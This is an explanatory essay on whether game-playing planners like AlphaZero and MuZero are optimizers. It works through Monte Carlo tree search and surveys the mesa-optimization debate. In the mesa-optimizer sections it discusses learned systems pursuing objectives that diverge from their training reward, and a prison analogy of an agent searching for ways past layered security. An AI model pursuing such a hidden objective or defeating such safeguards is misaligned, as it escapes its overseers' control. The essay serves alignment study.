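# Whether planning agents that maximise a learned value function are optimizers

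## How an agent plans with a learned value function

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting where each would lead. Many such agents score the predicted outcomes with a value function, an estimate, learned from experience, of how well things will go from a given situation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, works this way, and its successors AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero share the basic design. People who write about AI safety disagree on whether systems like these are optimizers and, if so, what they optimise. Some judge by the search a system runs internally, others by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Part of the disagreement is only about the word, but much of it depends on how these programs choose a move, which is less straightforward than picking the one with the highest estimated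 value.

### Model, value and choice

The agent has a world model that predicts which state each action leads to, a value function that scores each predicted state, and a choice rule that picks the action with the highest score (the argmax). Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the split between looking ahead and scoring to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its scoring function by hand, whereas programs in the AlphaGo family learn theirs through training.

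The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score, and He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, set it out compactly. At each step the agent observes the state s of its environment and selects an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward r. In Go the state is the board, an action is a move, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it goes on following that policy:

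V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s

The discount γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind used 1 for board games and 0.997 for Atari video games. At 0.997, a point scored about 230 steps from now counts half as much as one scored now.

The value of a position depends on who is going to play. A position that a professional would win may be hopeless for a beginner, so the same board has different values under different policies. Go has an optimal value function, which gives the result of each position under perfect play by both sides, but nobody can compute it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for a game, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The agent instead uses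 a neural network that approximates the optimal value function.

With these pieces the simplest planning agent follows a one-line rule:

choose the action a that maximises r(s,a) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the state the world model predicts will follow action a. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and leads to a state with value 5, while another gives no reward now and leads to a state with value 7. With γ = 0.9, the first action scores 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the second scores 0 + 6.3 = 6.3, so the agent takes the second.

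Unlike a planning agent, a policy on its own takes in the situation and returns a move without comparing explicitly predicted outcomes, though a trained network might do something similar internally. AlphaGo's main policy network needed about three milliseconds to return a move. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020), one of MuZero's developers, likens the policy to a human player's first guess after a quick glance at the board. He adds that either a policy network or a value network can play alone, by always taking the move that the policy rates most probable or the move that leads to the highest value.

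The one-step planner and the policy may choose the same moves but differ in what it would take to change them. If an engineer replaced V with its negative, the planner would start heading for lost positions on its next move, while the policy would carry on as before until someone retrained it. AlphaGo and its successors fall between the two because they plan using both a value function and a policy.

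### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent that looks only one step ahead relies heavily on its value function. A board position can look excellent but turn bad two moves later, and a network that has never seen that exact position may miss this. Searching deeper helps, but the tree of possible continuations is far too large to search in full. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go programs in 2006, builds only a small part of the tree, one simulation at a time, and runs most of its simulations through moves that look promising. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random playouts those early programs used to evaluate positions.

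*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the clearest version, which is used in AlphaGo Zero. The current position is the root of the tree. For every move, the search records N, the number of simulations that have gone through that move; Q, the average value those simulations found beneath it; and P, the policy prior, which is the probability the policy network initially gave the move. The agent now has two policies. Silver and colleagues call the raw network the policy prior and the whole procedure, including search, the behaviour policy.

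A simulation begins by selecting. Starting at the root, it takes the move with the highest score, goes to the resulting position, takes the highest-scoring move there, and so on until it runs off the edge of the tree. The score of a move is

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the number of visits to all the moves from that position together and c is a constant that sets how much exploring the search does. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the prior likes and the search has hardly tried. Each visit to a move raises the N in the denominator and cuts its own bonus. Visits to its rivals raise only ΣN, under a square root, so a neglected move slowly becomes more attractive. Early on the prior decides almost everything. Later Q takes over, because the bonuses of well-visited moves fade towards zero.

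The position just beyond the edge is a leaf. The search expands it by adding it to the tree with its legal moves, each starting with N = 0 and Q = 0. In the same step, the search evaluates the leaf with one pass through the neural network, which returns a value for the position and a prior for each legal move.

Next, in the backup, the search carries the leaf's value back up the path, adds one to N for every move on the path, and updates each Q, which is the average of the leaf values found beneath that move. In a two-player game, the networks evaluate each position for the player to move. The search therefore counts a leaf that is good for one player as bad for the other, and it chooses the simulated opponent's moves to favour the opponent.

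After a fixed number of simulations, or when time runs out, the agent plays a move. In competitive play it chooses the move at the root with the most visits, rather than the one with the highest Q. These are usually the same move after a long search, because the search visits moves with high Q more often, but they can differ after a short one. One reason to prefer the visit count is that a high Q averaged over three simulations may be a fluke, whereas a move gets hundreds of visits only if its Q stays high.

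This agent maximises Q plus a bonus that comes from habit during the search, and a visit count at the end. Neither step follows the textbook rule of maximising V over the next states.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The four DeepMind programs differ mainly in where the priors, the values and the world model come from. The developers of the first AlphaGo trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict strong human players' moves, and it predicted 57 percent correctly in games it had not seen. They improved a copy of this network by having it play earlier versions of itself. Then they trained a separate value network to predict the winner when the improved copy played both sides. During search, AlphaGo evaluated a leaf by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast but crude playout to the end of the game. The priors worked better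 when they came from the weaker network trained to imitate humans, so it seems that proposing good candidate moves is not quite the same skill as playing well. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans consider a varied handful of promising moves, while the self-play network had narrowed its choice to one.

AlphaGo Zero no longer used human games or rollouts. A single network with two outputs supplied the priors and the value. It started from random weights and learned entirely from self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

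*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's algorithm to chess and shogi, with changes that mostly simplified it. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. Because chess games can be drawn, AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. It no longer exploits the symmetries of the Go board. It also updates a single network continually, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a new network generated training games only after winning more than 55 percent of its trial games against the old one.

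In all three programs, the world model is the rules of the game, which DeepMind supplied. A simulator produces the position after each move in the search, lists the legal replies and detects when the game has ended. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero backs up the true result instead of the network's estimate.

MuZero has no such simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) builds it from three learned functions. A representation function turns the recent observations, say the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and an imagined action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes an internal state and returns a policy prior and a value. The search then runs much as before, except that the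 backup adds the discounted predicted rewards along the path to the value of the leaf. Atari scores can be of any size, so MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far, to make it comparable with the prior's bonus.

MuZero's world model is trained only to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. Its internal state need not resemble the board or the screen, or hold enough information to reconstruct them. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, where it can query the environment. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should have learned to keep predicting the same value. It therefore backs up only the network's estimates, never a true final result. MuZero still slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go.

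In experiments on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, He and colleagues found that the learned model's value predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that gathered the training data. The policy prior partly hides this weakness because it keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

Stockfish, the open-source chess program that AlphaZero played in 2017, uses alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax. Minimax values a position by assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta skips any branch that provably cannot change the result. The Stockfish of that time scored positions with handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, rather than a learned value function. It examined about 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and won none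 of their 100 games.

Silver and colleagues' program averages position values, while Stockfish takes the maximum or minimum. They argued that a neural network occasionally makes large errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree. Minimax instead passes the largest error up to the root.

That argument is now partly out of date, because Stockfish has since adopted neural networks while keeping its minimax search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small network, fast enough for an ordinary processor, that scores positions inside the same alpha-beta search, and reported a gain of more than 80 Elo points (Elo is the standard scale of playing strength). The developers had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth. They removed the handcrafted scoring in version 16.1, and for version 19 they used hundreds of billions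 of training positions that they had rescored with a strong network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Today's Stockfish is therefore also an agent that searches with a learned value function. It follows the maximising rule more literally than AlphaZero does, because it uses no learned prior when scoring moves and backs up the best value rather than an average.

### How search results train the policy

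In AlphaGo Zero and its successors the search does a second job besides choosing moves. It produces the examples from which the network learns.

The program plays games against itself and runs a full search at every turn, with 1,600 simulations in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. For each position it stores the share of root visits that each move received, written π, and when the game is over it adds the result z. Training then adjusts the network so that, given the position, its prior p comes closer to π and its value v comes closer to z. Both aims are in one loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

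loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the prior equals the visit shares. The improved network guides the next round of searches, so they start from better priors and values. Their visit shares then become the next targets. AlphaGo Zero trained this way on 4.9 million games in its first three days.

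The loop works because a search usually chooses better than the prior it began with. Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes a policy and returns a stronger one. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) explains that training teaches the prior to predict what the whole program will eventually decide, so that it can bypass the compute-intensive search. He adds that a better prior also makes the search stronger, so the prior's target keeps changing.

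The training is somewhat circular because both sides of the policy term come from the network. When a reader of *MuZero Intuition* asked about this, Schrittwieser agreed, but replied that a search combines many value estimates, and the combination is a better guide than any single pass of the network. The other term ties the training to actual game results, because z records who won.

MuZero's training loop has one more target, because the network must also learn to predict reward. Training runs the learned model for five imagined steps alongside a stretch of recorded play, and at each step compares the predicted reward, value and policy with the record. Atari games can last half an hour, so their value target is calculated without waiting for the game to finish. It is the sum of the real rewards over a limited number of steps, plus the value that a search estimated at the end of those steps.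 Training on Atari therefore corrects the agent's estimates partly by comparing them with another of its own estimates.

None of this works if the search only looks at moves with a high prior probability. During self-play, DeepMind therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter in AlphaGo Zero, so that any move has some chance of a visit. AlphaZero also chooses its self-play moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, but in matches it always plays the most-visited move.

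### An example with three moves

A position with three legal moves shows how the prior and the value function both affect the choice of move. The policy prior gives move A 0.6, move B 0.3 and move C 0.1. The value function ranks them in the opposite order, with A at 0.50, B at 0.55 and C at 0.70 on a scale from 0 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win). In this example, these values are fixed, so every simulation through a move returns the same number. The constant c is 1, and Q is 0 for any move the search has not tried. ΣN includes one visit for the root, since otherwise every move would score zero at the start and the prior could not break the tie.

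Without search, the policy plays A. The one-step rule, with no immediate reward and no discount, compares three values and plays C. MCTS's move depends on how long it runs.

On the first simulation √ΣN is 1, so the scores are just the priors, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits A. On the second, ΣN is 2 and A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.92, against 0.42 for B and 0.14 for C. A has the highest score through the sixth simulation. On the seventh, A's six visits have lowered its score to 0.73, while the score of B, which is still unvisited, has risen to 0.79. The search visits B on that simulation and the next three.

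The value function gives C the highest value of the three, 0.70, but the search doesn't evaluate C until the 44th simulation. Until then, C's score is only 0.1 × √ΣN, and the search selects C once this exceeds the other two scores. After that, C's Q of 0.70 keeps its score the highest, so the search selects it in every simulation up to the 90th. C passes A in total visits on the 69th.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Move played |
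|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 50 | 25 | 18 | 7 | A |
| 100 | 27 | 18 | 55 | C |
| 1,000 | 93 | 61 | 846 | C |

After ten simulations, A has 60 percent of the visits and B has 40 percent, which is fairly close to the prior. After a thousand, C has about 85 percent, although the agent's network and formula are the same. An observer would say that the agent follows its policy if it ran ten simulations per search, and that it maximises its value function if it ran a thousand. The number of simulations varies at least as widely in real systems. MuZero ran 50 per search in Atari. AlphaZero ran 800 in training, and in its chess match it searched 80 thousand positions a second, or nearly five million in a minute.

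The exact crossing point is only a rough guide, because a real search finds new values as it goes deeper. MuZero's rescaling of Q would also shift the numbers, as would a higher default value for untried moves. Q = 0 treats an untried move as lost on the 0-to-1 scale, but as an even game on AlphaGo Zero's scale of −1 to +1. The dependence on the prior is less sensitive to these details. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the search would run more than 3,000 simulations before first visiting C, because B's score never drops below 0.55 once the search has tried it, and 0.01 × √ΣN takes that long to reach 0.55. With a prior of exactly zero, the search would never visit C.

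Training the network on search results changes later searches. Suppose the network learns the visit shares from the 100-simulation search perfectly, so that the new priors are 0.27 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.55 for C. A ten-simulation search then gives all ten simulations to C. If training had used the ten-simulation search, the targets would have been 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the network would have learned a prior of 0 for C. The noise at the root is meant to prevent this. It may also help that the network learns from millions of positions at once and applies what it learned in one to similar ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised to find that MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man well with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

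After the successful update, the policy alone would also play C, the move the search found. An observer who saw only the moves in this position could no longer tell whether the agent had searched.

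## The view that internal search makes a system an optimizer

One way to decide whether AlphaZero is an optimizer is to look at how it chooses moves rather than how well it plays. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score. An agent that simulates moves and rates the resulting positions with a value function fits this description closely.

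Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the purpose a system was optimised for and any goal the system itself pursues. Training pushes an image classifier towards making few errors. The finished classifier generally doesn't optimise anything, because it labels a photograph by running a fixed calculation, not by trying out labels to see which would cause the fewest errors.

### Why define optimisation by mechanism

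A definition could ignore the mechanism and say that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI safety researcher Filan gives two counterexamples, one of which is a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, so by this test it optimises for water staying in the bottle. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimising happened earlier, when a designer looked for a shape that would hold water. Filan credits much of this example to Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents.

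Filan admits that the cap isn't a very compelling example, because some results-based definitions already exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. His other example is his liver, which is too complicated to exclude on those grounds. Without it he would be dead and unable to earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him with more. The results test therefore counts it as optimizing his bank balance, which seems wrong.

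The test can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to thought experiments about people who seem responsible for an act although they could not have done otherwise. Similarly, suppose a second copy of AlphaZero would take over if the first failed. Removing the first copy would not change the results, so it does not count as an optimizer under the test, even while it is searching tens of thousands of positions a second.

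Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's source code before running it. He worried that a developer might train a neural network to control something without realising that the network was optimising for an objective of its own, which had so far happened to agree with the reward. Hubinger and colleagues reused his bottle cap example and also defined an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its inputs and outputs.

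### Why the criterion matters

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Filan objected to Hubinger that a definition based on behaviour ought to be easier to use, because training selects networks for their behaviour and researchers could say very little about what goes on inside them. Hubinger replied with an example in which a developer trains a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and rewards it for reaching the exit. This could produce a model that heads for exits or one that heads for green arrows, and the two would behave identically in training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, both may navigate well but end up in different places.

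This argument shows that behaviour in training cannot identify the objective, but behaviour in the new maze would identify it straight away. The argument therefore does not rule out a behavioural definition that covers every possible situation. Such a definition is hard to apply in practice, because developers want to know the objective before the model reaches the new maze. For that, they need to know which of the two models training tends to produce. Hubinger thinks this depends on properties of the internals, such as how simple each algorithm is, so he wants a definition that refers to them.

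He also argues that search should be singled out because a process that goes through many options and keeps the ones that meet some criterion selects strongly for that criterion. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the output will be whatever scores best on the slightly wrong version. Flipping the sign of the value function would redirect everything the planner from the previous section does, whereas a set of fixed habits has no single place where a small change would have that effect.

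Search also helps with situations that training never covered, and Hubinger and colleagues sketch a toy model of why. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options, so that picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing an algorithm that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of them. Each situation then receives

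(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and that an algorithm that does 10 bits of search takes up 100 of them. With one kind of situation, an agent with search gets 900 + 10 = 910 bits, compared with 1,000 for an agent without it. With 100 kinds of situation, the agent with search gets 9 + 10 = 19 bits in each, compared with 10 without it. The agent with search does better once there are more than ten kinds.

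Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes generous assumptions. The main one is that different situations have nothing in common, and a network that recognises similar positions can do far better than the model implies. Still, the model gives a fair idea of why programmers built search into their Go and chess programs, since almost every middle-game position in these games is new.

### The definition applied to the parts of AlphaZero

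On this view, AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use it as an example of one that programmers built on purpose, by combining hand-coded Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics. It searches over moves and the lines of play that follow them, and scores each line with the value network, or with the rules if the line reaches the end of the game.

Calling the value function the objective is a little too simple, because the search adds a bonus from the policy prior and then plays the most-visited move. In the three-move example, ten simulations never evaluated the move with the highest value. That doesn't disqualify the program as an optimizer, since the definition only requires that it search for high-scoring candidates, not that it find the best one.

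In the interview, Filan raised a related puzzle about a badly written maze program. A variable called my_utility holds the length of a path, and another called my_maximizer actually minimises, so the program finds the shortest path although its labels suggest it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what the label suggests, because the objective depends on the mechanism rather than the names. Filan then pointed out that real optimizers are imperfect, so inferring their objectives from what they achieve would make every mistake part of the objective. Hubinger replied that the concept is for systems that contain a search and a fairly coherent objective, and that many systems lack these. AlphaZero fits this description with a long search, but with ten simulations its choices depend so much on the prior that the description fits poorly.

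The value network alone is not an optimizer by this definition, which requires both a score and a search. The network supplies only the score. It receives one position and returns one number, with no candidates to choose between, so it resembles the image classifier. Adding a few lines of code that try every legal move and keep the one with the highest value would make the combined system an optimizer, without changing the network's weights.

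The policy network is harder to classify. When it plays alone, its final step compares the probabilities of a few hundred moves. Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, discusses a small network of this kind that moves towards a key if one is visible and otherwise moves along the wall. An observer might think it is planning how to collect keys, but its only selection is the final step, which takes the largest output, and Barnett finds it hard to see why anyone would call that an optimizer. The same reasoning would exclude AlphaZero's policy network, unless that network searches within its layers, which is an empirical question for a later section.

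Even so, the policy network's developers trained it to imitate the outcome of a search, so in unfamiliar situations it might go wrong in ways similar to a search. Vendrov (2022), in a comment under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, expects that the network alone does not search, but admits to being confused about this.

The training process is clearly an optimizer. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, searches for weights that lower the loss. In AlphaZero, its objective is to lower the prediction errors in the loss function, not to win games. Better predictions usually lead to more wins, but a developer could also train directly for the score, and *AlphaZeroES* (2024) reports that this outperforms minimising the planning loss.

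### Built planners and mesa-optimizers

On this view, AlphaZero involves two optimizers, the training process and the planner that plays the games. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, they call the model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. They draw a loose analogy to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants but produced brains that make plans for other ends, including plans to have no children.

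In this terminology, AlphaZero's planner is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote its search. A mesa-optimizer would be a network that learned to search during training, without being programmed to, because searching improved its results. If AlphaZero's policy network turned out to compare lines of play internally, it would be a mesa-optimizer inside a program that already searches.

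Hubinger and colleagues worry that mesa-optimizers might appear where nobody intended optimisation, and that they might pursue the wrong objective. Only the second worry applies to AlphaZero. Its developers knew it would search, but the value function that guides the search is learned and can be wrong. However, training compares AlphaZero's value estimates directly with the results of games, whereas it would evaluate a mesa-optimizer only by its actions. The mesa-objective could therefore be anything that led to good actions in training, such as heading for green arrows.

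Some systems fall between the built planner and the mesa-optimizer. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as an optimizer by design, is a network with a small tree search over internal states built into its architecture. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) goes further by making every step of the search learnable, including how to evaluate a leaf and how to pass the result back up the tree. The engineers provide the outline of the search, and training determines what happens in each part. The definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't specify how much of the search must come from training for a system to count as one.

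A built-in search might also make the network less likely to learn a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if the program already does the optimising the task needs, the network gains less by learning to optimise.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. Selection means trying out many candidates, getting feedback on each, and returning one. Bad candidates do no harm, since only the final output matters. Control means steering a single course of events as it unfolds. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each correction it makes affects which corrections are possible later.

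A thermostat is a simple controller that senses the temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heating on or off. It doesn't evaluate alternative futures. A guided missile may also use a simple model of where its target is heading, but Demski guesses that it calculates its course from formulas rather than by search (he says he isn't sure about actual missiles). If so, the missile has a world model and an aim but isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't search.

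A chess program uses both control and selection. It is a controller over the course of a game because it plays one sequence of moves against a real opponent and cannot take any back. It chooses each move by selection, comparing thousands of positions that never appear on the board. Demski describes this use of selection as the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

The two descriptions also give two measures of success. AlphaZero does well as a selector if it finds moves that score highly under its own model and value network, and as a controller if it wins. An agent with a poor value function could be an excellent selector and lose every game. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and the territory, and complains that people who conflate selection and control are confusing the map with the territory.

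The search also involves some control. Each simulation takes time, and time used on a bad branch cannot be recovered, so a good search has to choose which branch to try next based on what it has found so far. AlphaZero makes this choice with a formula that adds the prior's bonus to the average value. A search with no skill at choosing what to examine would make almost no progress in Go, so it seems wrong to think of the search as pure selection with habits added.

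Demski thinks both kinds of optimisation deserve study, and he does not say that Hubinger and colleagues drew the line in the wrong place. He admits at the end that he is still somewhat confused about how the two kinds relate.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Optimisation methods also differ in when the optimising happens. Direct optimisation works out an answer afresh for each new case, as a tree search does. Amortised optimisation learns a function from past cases and their solutions, then applies it to new ones. It is called amortised because training takes a large amount of computation, which is spread across the later answers, and each of those takes only one pass through a network.

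AlphaGo and its successors combine direct and amortised optimisation, with direct optimisation at the core. They choose each move by computing and comparing possible continuations during play. The policy prior and the value network are amortised. From AlphaGo Zero onwards, training on search results also turns direct optimisation into amortised optimisation.

More computing time affects the two kinds differently. In the three-move example, a longer search changed the chosen move, but the policy alone would have played the same move regardless of the time available. In principle, tree search using only the rules of chess could play arbitrarily well given enough time, and its moves could be arbitrarily different from any it had played before. An amortised player depends on how well its network generalises from the games in its training data.

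Direct optimisation is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimisation. The distinction is still useful because it describes the policy network better than "not an optimizer", a label that also fits a bottle cap. The policy is the product of many searches and applies their results to positions that no search has examined. It does not search when choosing a move, or at least nobody programmed it to.

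### Capable systems that the definition leaves out

Hubinger and colleagues focus on selection, which excludes some very capable controllers. Demski's example is a plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any explicit internal goal. He thinks systems start to resemble agents well before they contain a search. Two artificial examples are game-playing programs that played as though they were trying to win. Hubinger himself guesses that OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics, with perhaps a little search and no very coherent internal objective. Vendrov thinks the same of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

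Barnett objects that humans may not qualify as optimizers under this definition. He argues that people usually weigh three or four alternatives at most when they decide something, and that most of the work goes into coming up with those few. He also doubts that the brain compares them using an explicit objective function. If people are dangerous without being optimizers, an AI system could be too. Researchers who inspected a network for a stored objective might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

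One commenter on Barnett's post imagines designing a prison for three inmates. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on a way out. With five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, there is a 99.999 percent chance that Carol stays inside. Bob, like Alice, will work out how to make all five fail at once. Bob's habits are much more like Carol's, but the architect should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. Similarly, a system might run on habit nearly all the time and still be dangerous because of the small part of its behaviour that comes from search.

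That answers the point about human habits fairly well, since people clearly do plan sometimes. It is a weaker answer to Barnett's wider point, because it doesn't show that a system without search must be safe. Hubinger and colleagues leave this open. They assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". In the same discussion, one of the paper's co-authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals, however described, can differ from the reward that shaped it. Hubinger still thought the models he worried about most would search internally, at least to the extent that people do, but he was not certain.

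AlphaZero plainly searches, so it counts as an optimizer under this definition despite the gap. The gap matters more if someone concludes from the definition that removing the search and keeping the policy would leave a system with no aims worth worrying about.

### What counts as a search

The definition also sets no minimum amount of search, so strictly speaking, an agent that compares only two moves is searching. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that, read literally, the definition might even cover some forms of linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, and the attention layers of a language model, which scan many inputs and weight some more heavily than others. It therefore treats mesa-optimisation as a matter of degree. Vendrov similarly says that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers.

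Counting candidates can mislead, though, if something else has already ruled out most of the options. *Searching for Search* (2022) suggests asking where the bits of optimisation come from. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so choosing one takes about eight bits. If the policy prior reduces them to four serious candidates and the search picks one of those, the prior has supplied about six bits and the search two. The search may well decide the game, but by this measure it supplied a quarter of the optimisation.

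Nobody seems to have turned these ideas into a test that could be applied to source code. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer. In a later review of his bottle cap post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, no one had developed the kind of definition he had asked for.

People also mean different things by "search", as a long exchange between Vendrov and the alignment researcher John Wentworth showed. Vendrov uses the word narrowly, for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth uses it for a general problem-solving method that takes a goal from some broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. He calls enumerating options "brute force search" and considers it wildly inefficient. He points out that gradient descent gets hardly any of its power from evaluating candidates,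 because the gradient gives the direction to move. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

Vendrov answered that gradient descent and other standard search algorithms still evaluate the objective on millions of candidates in realistic problems. People evaluate perhaps a few dozen, so he considered human reasoning "not very search-like". He also argued that it would be strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search, because it solves linear equations step by step and never tries out a possible answer. Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover every problem-solving method, even a lookup table. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. He added that AI researchers have traditionally used "search" this broadly, and that the arguments about mesa-optimizers depend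 on that usage. Vendrov agreed to say "selection" for what he meant.

Wentworth seems right about what those arguments depend on. Training is supposed to favour search because one compact method can handle many situations, and that reason concerns the method's generality, not whether it lists options. But Vendrov's narrow sense of search is easier to check. A researcher can count the positions a program evaluates, whereas it is much less clear what to look for inside a network that might be solving problems by abstraction.

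AlphaZero is about as clear a case of search in the narrow sense as there is. Whether it counts in the broad sense depends on which part of the system one means. The tree search is general, since it can play shogi if it is given the rules and a network trained on the game. The trained Go player is less flexible, because nobody can give it a new goal at the start of a game. An engineer could replace its value function with one that rewards something else, but the search would still use its first simulations on the moves to which the old policy prior assigns high probability.

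## The view that an optimizer is whatever is best predicted as one

On a second view of optimisation, a system optimises a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict what it does. For example, someone playing against AlphaZero sees its moves but not its search tree, and their most useful guess about the next move is that it will help AlphaZero win. Whether a system searches internally, which was the test in the previous section, is a separate question on this view.

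### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this way of thinking in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical signals through the circuits, which would work in principle but take an enormous amount of labour. From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes certain goals and information about the board to the computer, works out the most reasonable move given them, and predicts that the computer will make it.

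In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. He considered the choice of stance a practical one. For the same machine, an opponent would take the intentional stance, a programmer the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. He also thought it misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because an observer who spoke of its "information store" and "goal specifications" instead would make the same predictions.

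On this view, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. AlphaZero is a hard case for this view, because anyone with its code, its weights and enough computing power can find its next move by running a copy, without supposing that it has a goal. Dennett considers an extreme version of this problem in *The intentional stance*, where he imagines super-physicists who forecast the closing Dow Jones average by tracking every particle on Wall Street. He answers that they would still miss a real pattern, since countless other movements of particles would have placed the same order for the same shares. Similarly, running a copy of AlphaZero to find its move in one position doesn't show that it would probably have won even if the opponent had replied with a different move.

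Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which makes the view look too generous. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett suggests a stricter condition, that attributing a goal should group behaviours which a description of the mechanism would not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that these behaviours share with each other but not with the rest of what the animal does. Supposing that the animal wants food does group them. A thermostat fails the condition because describing its one switch already covers every case. AlphaZero seems to meet it. Its sacrifices, captures and quiet defensive moves look nothing alike, and although each received the most visits in a search, its blunders did too, so the visit counts don't separate these moves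 from the rest of its play.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position for AI safety researchers, recommends that they stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one.

### Forecasting the result without the move

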